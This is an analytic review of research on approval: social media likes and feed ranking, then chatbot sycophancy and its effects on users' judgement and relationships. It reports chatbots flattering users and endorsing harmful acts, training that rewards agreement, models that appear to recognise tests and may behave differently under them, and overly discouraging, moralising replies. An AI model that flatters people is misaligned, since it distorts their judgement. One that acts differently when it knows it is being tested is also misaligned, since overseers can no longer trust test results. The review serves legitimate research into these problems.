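Wallace and Buil asked people to imagine a post receiving many more or many fewer likes than they wanted, with the count either visible to followers or hidden. Those who imagined more likes expected to feel less lonely but more upset, hostile, ashamed, nervous and afraid. These negative feelings averaged 3.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 among those who imagined fewer likes. Wallace and Buil suggest that success brings pressure to keep looking good. A simpler explanation is that many participants weren't paying attention. Of 436 people, the researchers kept only the 280 who could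 correctly say what they had just read. Far more people failed this check after imagining few likes than after imagining many, so the remaining groups were no longer truly random.

### Creators and the ranking system

For people who post for a living, reach can matter more than likes. The media scholar Taina Bucher wrote in 2012 that Facebook's ranking exposed users to a "threat of invisibility", since a post ranked low might go unseen. In 2019 Sophie Bishop described how beauty vloggers on YouTube traded theories about what the recommender system favoured, a practice she called algorithmic gossip. Such research can show how creators make sense of ranking, but not how many of them are distressed by it.

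Much of creators' worry about ranking may be about income rather than approval. The worry is about approval when a creator whose income is secure still feels that a bad week of views is a judgement on them.

Such a creator is likely to misread the numbers. Views could fall because the company changed its ranking, competitors posted more that day, or the video was dull, and the creator usually can't tell which. The learning rule uses only the number. A creator who gets used to 10,000 views will be disappointed by 5,000 even if everyone who saw the video loved it.

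### Whether feeds give people what they say they want

Feeds learn from behaviour such as clicks and likes, which researchers call revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. If a feed reflected who a person is, one might expect the two to match reasonably well.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them.

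*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) finds a similar gap among young adults. Feeds based on what they said they wanted differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than a randomly ordered feed did. This suggests that, at least for news, ranking by engagement took people further from what they asked for than no ranking would have. The difference was greatest at the top of the feed, where engagement ranking put less trustworthy posts.

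Giving people what they ask for might flatter them in another way, by showing them only views they already hold. Milli and colleagues found signs of this when they ranked tweets by stated preference, although that feed also contained less anger and hostility. In the 2026 study of young adults, by contrast, the feeds participants curated contained about as much material from across the political spectrum as the engagement-maximising feed. Nearly a third of the people interviewed were political independents, which may partly explain the difference.

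How people express their wishes also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that when researchers built each participant's feed from an interview about what they wanted, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. When participants filled in a structured form instead, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people seem to find it hard to describe a good feed unaided. Feeds also shouldn't always follow what people say they want, because someone who asks for more foreign news may be describing the person they would like to be.

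*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment, tested whether ranking posts differently changes how people feel. 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and another that added news from reliable sources.

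On average across the five, hostility between supporters of opposing parties fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use rose by about 19 seconds on X and fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the apps on their phones still saw normal feeds there. The new feeds also targeted political hostility and news, not approval. This is good evidence that making a desktop feed less hostile doesn't make people much happier, but it is little evidence of how being liked or ignored affects them.

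### The dispute over well-being

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms well-being. The most direct test is to pay people to stop using it. In 2025 Velasco Rivera, Wilkins and colleagues, including the economist Hunt Allcott and several Meta employees, published the largest such experiment. According to Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), it covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. More than a quarter deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while the rest did so for only the first week.

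Leaving Instagram improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.04 standard deviations, a very small effect. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson told Reason that the study provides no reliable evidence that cutting back improves mental health, and that little can be learned about ordinary life from the weeks before an election. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, so the participants may have been unusual. They also knew whether they had quit, and people who expect a break to help may report that it did.

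Other evidence suggests more harm. The Jakarta Post (2025) describes court filings from a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta. According to the filings, Meta ran its own study in 2020, found that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and then stopped the research. These findings are hard to weigh because Meta considered them tainted and the news report gives no effect sizes. When Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, mental health worsened at colleges that had it compared with those still waiting. The comparison is clever, but Facebook then had neither a like button nor anything resembling today's feeds.

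Fortune (2023) cited an Oxford study of 2 million people's well-being between 2005 and 2022 as reassurance. But trends across so many people could hide harm to a minority, such as teenagers who are unusually sensitive to rejection.

Quitting probably has a small benefit on average, at least for the kind of people who join these studies. But someone who quits Instagram gives up likes, the feed, friends' messages and a lot of screen time all at once, so even a large benefit wouldn't show that seeking approval had been the problem. To isolate the effect of likes, researchers would need to hide only the like count in a trial with thousands of participants. The 21-day trial came close to this design, but not at that scale.

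## Why chatbots approve of their users, and what it does to judgement

Instagram could let users hide like counts, but a chatbot's approval is in the wording of its replies, so it can't be hidden in the same way. Some of that approval is deserved, but even deserved approval is sycophantic if the chatbot would have given it regardless of merit.

### Agreement, affirmation and encouragement

The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false statement. For example, a user asks whether the capital of France is London, as they believe, and the chatbot says yes. Most early research measured this kind because anyone can look up the right answer.

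It is harder to tell whether a chatbot is right to approve of what someone did. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. It can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you" both disagrees with them and flatters them.

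Encouragement is warranted when the facts support it. A nervous student who has written a good essay should hear that it is good. The same praise would be flattery if the essay were poor, so a single reply often can't show whether a chatbot is sycophantic. We would also need to know what it would say about a worse essay.

Suppose a man promised to drive his sister to the airport, overslept after a night out and missed her calls. She missed her flight and won't speak to him. He tells a chatbot that she is overreacting, given how often he has helped her. It could reply in at least three ways:

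- Flattering: "You've done so much for her, and one mistake doesn't change that. Give her space until she's ready to apologise."
- Neutral: "That sounds like a stressful day for both of you. You could message her now or wait until things are calmer."
- Challenging: "It hurts to be shut out, especially when you've helped her so often. But she missed her flight because she was relying on you. I'd apologise and offer to pay for the new ticket."

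The challenging reply is also kind, so a chatbot can disagree without being cold. The neutral reply partly supports him because it doesn't question his version of events. When Cheng and colleagues tested neutral replies, people often took them as approval. But the chatbot has heard only his side, and the challenging reply would be unfair if the sister had told him the wrong time.

### How training produces agreement

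Sycophancy can begin with a small bias in how people rate answers. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. If the people who compare answers for a developer share this preference, the reward model trained on their choices will score agreement higher.

Training can then magnify the bias. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that takes the user's side 55% of the time. In the usual reward model, this corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. Developers train the chatbot towards higher scores but usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty has strength β, the ideal result of this training is a chatbot that takes the user's side with probability

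1 / (1 + e^(−0.2/β))

With β set at 0.1, the probability that the chatbot agrees is 88%. Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can therefore produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time. These numbers are invented, and in practice a more accurate answer may score enough extra points to outweigh the bonus for agreeing.

Once the chatbot is in use, the company can also train it on reactions from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. A user may well click thumbs-down when the chatbot tells him to apologise to his sister, even if the advice is good.

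### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

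During training, OpenAI scores each reply on qualities such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each score shapes how the chatbot behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

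OpenAI's usual tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. That is plausible, but neither statement describes a test that removed only the thumbs-up score, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. The A/B test is more informative because it shows that users can like a version that its developer soon considers unsafe, so a company that relied on such tests alone would have kept the update.

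### Training a chatbot to be warm

A chatbot can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The training examples covered many kinds of request, including technical and factual ones.

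The researchers tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.

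The gap in error rates grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user also mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, the warm versions had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, and the warm one sympathises and agrees.

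Sycophancy explains only part of the loss of accuracy. The warm versions were 6.8 points less accurate than the originals even when the user's message contained no emotional remark and no false belief to agree with. The gap was 12.1 points when the message contained both. Warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general, and especially when an accurate answer meant contradicting the user.

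Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors in the warm models. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the damage.

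One possible explanation is that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model that learns from human writing picks up both habits together. Kirk and colleagues, who adjusted their chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, also found more sycophancy in the friendlier versions, so the link doesn't depend on one method of training. But it may not be inevitable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they did not test this. When they instructed models to be warm, rather than training them to be, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently.

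### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the figure was 48%. Humans affirmed the user in 39% of these cases, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate, so the 48% appears to mean percentage points. That would put the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would put them at about 58%.

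The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. In an example The Decoder describes, GPT-4o praised the intentions of someone who had left their rubbish in a park.

The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, and some readers may have disagreed with it. Reddit users also have their own norms about what people owe each other, so a chatbot that differs from them isn't always wrong. The researchers found similar results with judgements from paid online workers, so the finding is less likely to reflect just one forum's standards.

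A third test used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on average, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model took a side in only 1,432 replies. If it approved in 47% of those, it endorsed roughly one statement in ten overall, which is still worrying, but much less so than 47% would be. The results for the general advice questions also leave out replies that didn't take a side, and there the typical model took a side in 885 of 3,027 replies.

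### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts, in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They then read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

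The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattering replies than after disapproving ones. All ratings use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
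| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People were harder to influence about their own quarrels, presumably because they already had an opinion. On average, they rated their feeling of being in the right at about 4.2 with the disapproving chatbot and 5.2 with the flattering one. Their willingness to make amends averaged about 4.9 with the disapproving chatbot and 4.4 with the flattering one, so it was above the midpoint of the scale in both cases.

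In the first experiment, some replies were warm and human-like while others were plain and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, although AI had written all of them. People trusted replies less when they believed AI had written them, but flattering replies swayed people just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

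Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, the effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

The closest thing to a measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Nobody sent these messages, and the researchers did not check whether participants later made peace. The results therefore show what people intend to do after one reply or a short conversation, but can't show what months of flattery would do.

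The experiments also had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply. The flattering chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the disapproving one may have made them more apologetic. Both probably happened, but the experiments can't separate the two effects.

In the third experiment, we also don't know who was really at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked about fairly minor and ambiguous quarrels. Some participants who felt more in the right after talking to the flattering chatbot may well have been right. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy distorts people's judgement, but the experiment with real quarrels shows only that a chatbot can shift judgement by about a point. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of distortion, if we accept the Reddit verdicts.

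The title also refers to dependence, but the researchers measured trust and willingness to use the chatbot again. Someone can have both without needing the chatbot to manage their feelings.

The main results barely changed between the preprint and the published paper. The headline difference between models and humans went from 50% to 49%, and the figure for general advice went from 47% to 48%. The preprint had two experiments with 1,604 people, and their effects on judgement are the same in the published version. That version adds the experiment in which the researchers varied the stated source, with 801 more people.

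### Sycophancy in newer models

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which covered about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. An automated grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

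The 9% can't be compared directly with the 51% on the Reddit posts. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers had been at fault, while many people who ask Claude for guidance have done nothing wrong, which gives Claude little occasion to be sycophantic. The grader was also a Claude model and may have missed failings it shares. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of its judgements by hand.

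Relationships were the subject of 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones, because Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about them. Anthropic points out that people pushed back more often on this subject (in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% on others), and that sycophancy was twice as common when people pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). The extra pushback can explain very little of the difference. If pushback is six percentage points more common, and sycophancy is nine points more common when it occurs, the overall rate rises by only about half a point. It probably matters more that the chatbot hears only one side of the story. Claude sometimes agreed outright that a partner was in the wrong, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

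Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems that imitated the ways users put pressure on Claude. It tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. When one user asked whether their texts were clingy, Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 explained that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic changed many other things between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

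Making a chatbot less flattering can also make it more discouraging, and constant disapproval helps a user with a good idea no more than constant praise does. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common.

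Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, an article in Russian, reports on a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, which cover only its own models.

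Newer models are also better at recognising such tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, a judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. A model that flatters less when it recognises a test would seem less sycophantic in tests than it is with users. Testing models on real conversations, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, should reduce this problem, though a model might still recognise the test.

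## Whether people come to expect the same approval from other people

Frequent approval from a chatbot might also change how people feel about their friends and family. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot every evening about her difficult manager, and it always replies that she handled him well. When she tells her sister the latest story, her sister asks whether she might have been a bit rude to him. The woman would have thought about the question a year ago, but now she feels that her sister is being disloyal by asking it. After her next bad day, she doesn't phone her sister.

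The worry is older than language models. Maleki (2025), in *Beyond Dependency*, quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who wrote of robots that once people get used to companionship "without demands", life with other people may seem overwhelming. The full argument has five steps:

1. Chatbots affirm people more readily than other people do.
2. Users feel understood as a result.
3. This raises the standard by which they judge conversations with people.
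4. Human company then satisfies them less.
5. They withdraw from it.

Most of the evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with a total of 3,075 Americans. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. They instructed GPT-4o to act either as a flattering chatbot, which agreed with users and supported their views, or as a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because language models lean towards agreement even without such instructions, the researchers ran the neutral replies through the model again to remove affirming language.

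### Approval from chatbots and from friends

Chatbots seem to affirm people more readily than strangers do, as Cheng and colleagues found. But the humans in their comparison, such as Reddit readers, had no particular loyalty to the person asking. A sister or an old friend also tends to hear only one side of a quarrel, and may well take that side. The argument depends on chatbots being more affirming than the people a user would otherwise talk to, and that gap is probably smaller than the one between chatbots and strangers.

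Another experiment suggests that ordinary chatbots resemble deliberately affirming ones. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot affected people much as the affirming one did. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how people reacted to the default chatbot, not how often it agreed with them.

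### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues first asked what kinds of support people want. In one study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it would be to get each kind of support from someone close to them, and the others rated how important it would be to get it from an AI. In another study, 391 people discussed such a situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave them. The table shows the differences as Cohen's d.

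| Kind of support | Wanted more from a person than from AI | Rated higher from the flattering chatbot than from the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

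People looked to each other mainly for emotional and esteem support, and the flattering chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one. If one user of each chatbot were picked at random, the flattering chatbot's user would give the higher rating for esteem support about 70% of the time. The flattering chatbot was no better as a source of information.

Neither study had people talk to a friend, so they can't show whether a flattering chatbot provides as much emotional support as a friend would. They also can't separate the effects of agreement and sympathy, and a kind friend can sympathize while disagreeing. The neutral chatbot, which had its affirming language removed, was probably less comforting than such a friend. If sympathy is enough to make people feel understood, a company could make its chatbot less sycophantic without losing much of this emotional support.

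In the longest of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the flattering chatbot, the neutral one, one that questioned their views, or no AI at all. People in the three chatbot groups had four conversations a week for three weeks. Each time, they chose one of 16 personal topics, in areas such as relationships, careers and everyday habits. People who used the flattering or neutral chatbot felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by, even though the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. Ratings of the flattering chatbot started higher and rose faster.

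In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, the feeling of being understood declined over a month, and faster with friendlier chatbots. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to say why their results differ. In both, though, the more affirming or friendlier chatbot made people feel more understood on average.

### A higher standard for people

Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with the flattering or the neutral chatbot. Participants then predicted how a conversation about it would go with a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice. Compared with those who had used the neutral chatbot, those who had used the flattering one expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by that person (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough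 (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when participants had a friend or relative in mind.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot can lead users to expect more of other people. A simpler explanation is that people who feel they have already dealt with a problem see another conversation about it as a chore. The woman with the difficult manager might not want to tell the story again to anyone, however understanding her sister is. Nobody in the study went on to have the conversation, so we don't know whether they would have found it disappointing.

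The learning rule that describes how people come to expect likes doesn't settle whether they would expect the same approval from other people, either. Someone who gets constant approval from a chatbot should come to expect it from the chatbot, but they may keep a separate expectation for people. Few dog owners, for example, expect their spouse to greet them as excitedly as their dog does.

The three-week trial measured this more directly. At the end, people who used the flattering chatbot did not feel significantly less understood by other people than those who used the neutral one (d = −0.08). If their standards had risen much, the drop would probably have been clearer. A small drop is still possible, because the reported p-value of 0.295 implies a 95% confidence interval for d from about −0.23 to 0.07.

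Some people compare their friends with a chatbot. Maleki interviewed 10 young users of Character.AI, one of whom always compared the AI's character with people's "real-life flaws". Another wanted people to "treat me like AI does" and avoided seeing them often. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found that users valued the chatbots' constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance", neither of which a friend can offer. But people who already find others disappointing have more reason to use a companion chatbot, and interviews can't establish whether the disappointment or the chatbot use came first.

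### Satisfaction with other people

The best evidence that human company becomes less satisfying is a small difference in the three-week trial. Both groups were fairly satisfied with their real-world social interactions, but people with the flattering chatbot rated them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot (d = 0.20).

The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction, but as an exploratory outcome rather than one of the trial's four main ones. The flattering chatbot made no significant difference to three of the main outcomes: how understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility (a willingness to accept that they might be wrong), and whether they rated themselves above other people. It did affect the fourth, how inclined people were to ask AI instead of friends and family for advice. Because the trial also measured many other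 things, the result for satisfaction needs repeating.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that satisfaction was lower because the chatbot came close to making users feel as understood as the people in their lives did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by others than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the flattering group. In their statistical model, this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This doesn't establish the cause, though, because the gap depends partly on how understood people feel by others. Someone who had a bad week with their friends would tend to report both a narrower gap and less satisfaction, whatever the chatbot had done.

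Another possible explanation is that people became less satisfied because their relationships got worse, not because their standards changed. The flattering chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people more strongly intended to act on it. Someone who follows such advice in a disagreement with a flatmate may well have a worse conversation.

In an additional study of 1,099 people, the researchers found that discussing a conflict once with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Flattery did make people feel more in the right in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but those experiments compared flattery with disapproval. Blame could also build up over twelve conversations even if it doesn't after one.

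It is also unclear which chatbot caused the difference in satisfaction. The neutral chatbot presented several points of view, which might have helped people understand their friends and enjoy their company more. In that case, the flattering chatbot would have failed to help rather than done harm. People who used no AI would be the natural comparison, but they took only the first and last surveys, while the chatbot users also answered weekly questions.

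Ibrahim and colleagues do compare the well-being of the group without AI with that of the chatbot users. People who used any of the three chatbots had somewhat better well-being, although the evidence was only suggestive, and the flattering chatbot did no better or worse than the other two. The group without AI had nothing to do between surveys, so this small benefit might have come from reflecting on a problem four times a week, which people could also do in a diary.

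Everyone in the trial discussed personal dilemmas, where uncritical agreement can do a lot of damage. The effect would probably be smaller for someone whose chatbot mostly compliments their recipes. It could be larger with companion chatbots that remember their users, or after years of use, but the trial tested neither.

### Time spent with other people

Over the three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot spent about as much time with other people as those with the neutral one (d = −0.03). The only one of the five studies to test whether people withdraw from others, the last step of the argument, therefore did not find that they do. However, with roughly 340 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a reduction of 0.1 standard deviations. Three weeks may also be too short to see a change, since a person might be a little less satisfied with their friends for a year before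 turning down an invitation.

Time spent together may also be the wrong thing to measure. The woman with the difficult manager could keep having lunch with her sister every Sunday but confide in the chatbot about work instead. The finding that people felt they had already talked enough fits this possibility, and so does the change in whom they wanted to ask for advice. In the three-week trial, the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family and their inclination to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it as to ask the people close to them.

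This shift resembles the one Shi and colleagues found after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, and both are only stated preferences. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, treat reduced socialising as a possible harm that still needs research. They point out that a chatbot may provide some of the benefits of a relationship without the user having to give anything in return.

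### Choosing a chatbot that agrees

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people exchange a few messages with each of the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, without labels and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the one third expected by chance. Flattery would have less opportunity to change people's expectations if they disliked it once they had something to compare it with.

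Participants who chose the flattering chatbot did so mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective. So at least some people seem to know what they are giving up. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people often described a flattering chatbot as fair. Perhaps people recognise flattery more easily when they can compare it with an alternative.

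Three exchanges provide limited evidence. The preference for flattery might shrink with use, as the greater appeal of friendlier chatbots did in the British trial.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to solve the problem, and that developers will have to make the models less sycophantic. They are probably right about most users, but 45% of participants chose the neutral or challenging chatbot, so the option could still help many people. It can also be easy to provide. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to just agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions.

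### The case for social friction

Some psychologists think constant approval would do harm even if people still enjoyed each other's company. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues this in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* on the work by Cheng and colleagues. According to TechCentral.ie, she considers social friction, which includes pushback, criticism and misunderstandings, essential for moral growth and a sense of responsibility. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says of friction that "we learn from it" even though it feels bad, and that people who get distorted feedback become less able to navigate social life. Myra Cheng, who has a similar worry, told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it very easy to avoid friction with other people.

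On this view, the sister's question about the manager is useful because it is uncomfortable. The woman learns from it how her behaviour looks to someone who likes her, and she can use that at work the next day. If she told only the chatbot about her quarrels, she could lose this benefit even while seeing her sister every week. The finding that people spent no less time with others is therefore a weak objection to Perry. The lack of any effect on intellectual humility is a stronger one, since people who get honest feedback less often should presumably become surer of themselves. But the comparison was with a neutral chatbot, which didn't challenge people either.

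In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) define friction as difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. They argue that a moderate amount is best, because people learn nothing from too little and are overwhelmed by too much. They regard loneliness as a kind of friction, since it can prompt someone to call a friend they haven't seen for months, and they worry that a chatbot might soothe the feeling without leading to the call. They wouldn't withhold chatbots from an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, but they are more concerned about adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships.

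The argument by Zohar and colleagues is weakest where it extends the value of effort from work to relationships, largely by analogy. Much of the evidence they cite comes from learning and intellectual tasks, where a student who struggles with a problem remembers the answer better. People plausibly learn from a friend who disagrees with them, but much of the friction in real relationships teaches very little. One of the Character.AI users Maleki interviewed had tried confiding in friends and family, who "brushed me off". That person probably learned to stop confiding in them rather than growing morally from the experience.

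Hall and Hart's experiment offers some evidence that friction is useful, since people felt they had learned more from the chatbot that challenged them. It also suggests that a chatbot could provide this friction. A company could build one that disagrees with users when they are wrong, although fewer people might choose it.

### Whether approval can give people confidence

The opposite view is that approval from a chatbot can help people approach others. Someone with social anxiety already expects criticism and rejection, and may avoid conversations as a result. If a chatbot responds kindly while they practise asking a classmate to lunch, they may be more willing to ask in person. The chatbot would then be a secure base, and its affirmation would lead to more human contact. This fits the idea that a moderate amount of friction is best, because an anxious person may already face too much.

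Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, provide some evidence that people come to expect the same approval from other people. They asked 176 students in South Korea to talk to Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student, at least three times a week for four weeks. The students' average social anxiety score fell from 25.3 to 23.2, a drop of about 0.15 of the initial standard deviation.

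That is a small improvement, and the study had no control group. The students began with more social anxiety than is typical at Korean universities, and people who join a study when they feel worse than usual tend to improve anyway. Some may also have got to know their classmates as the semester went on. More importantly, none of the questionnaires measured how much contact the students had with other people, which may not increase even when social anxiety falls.

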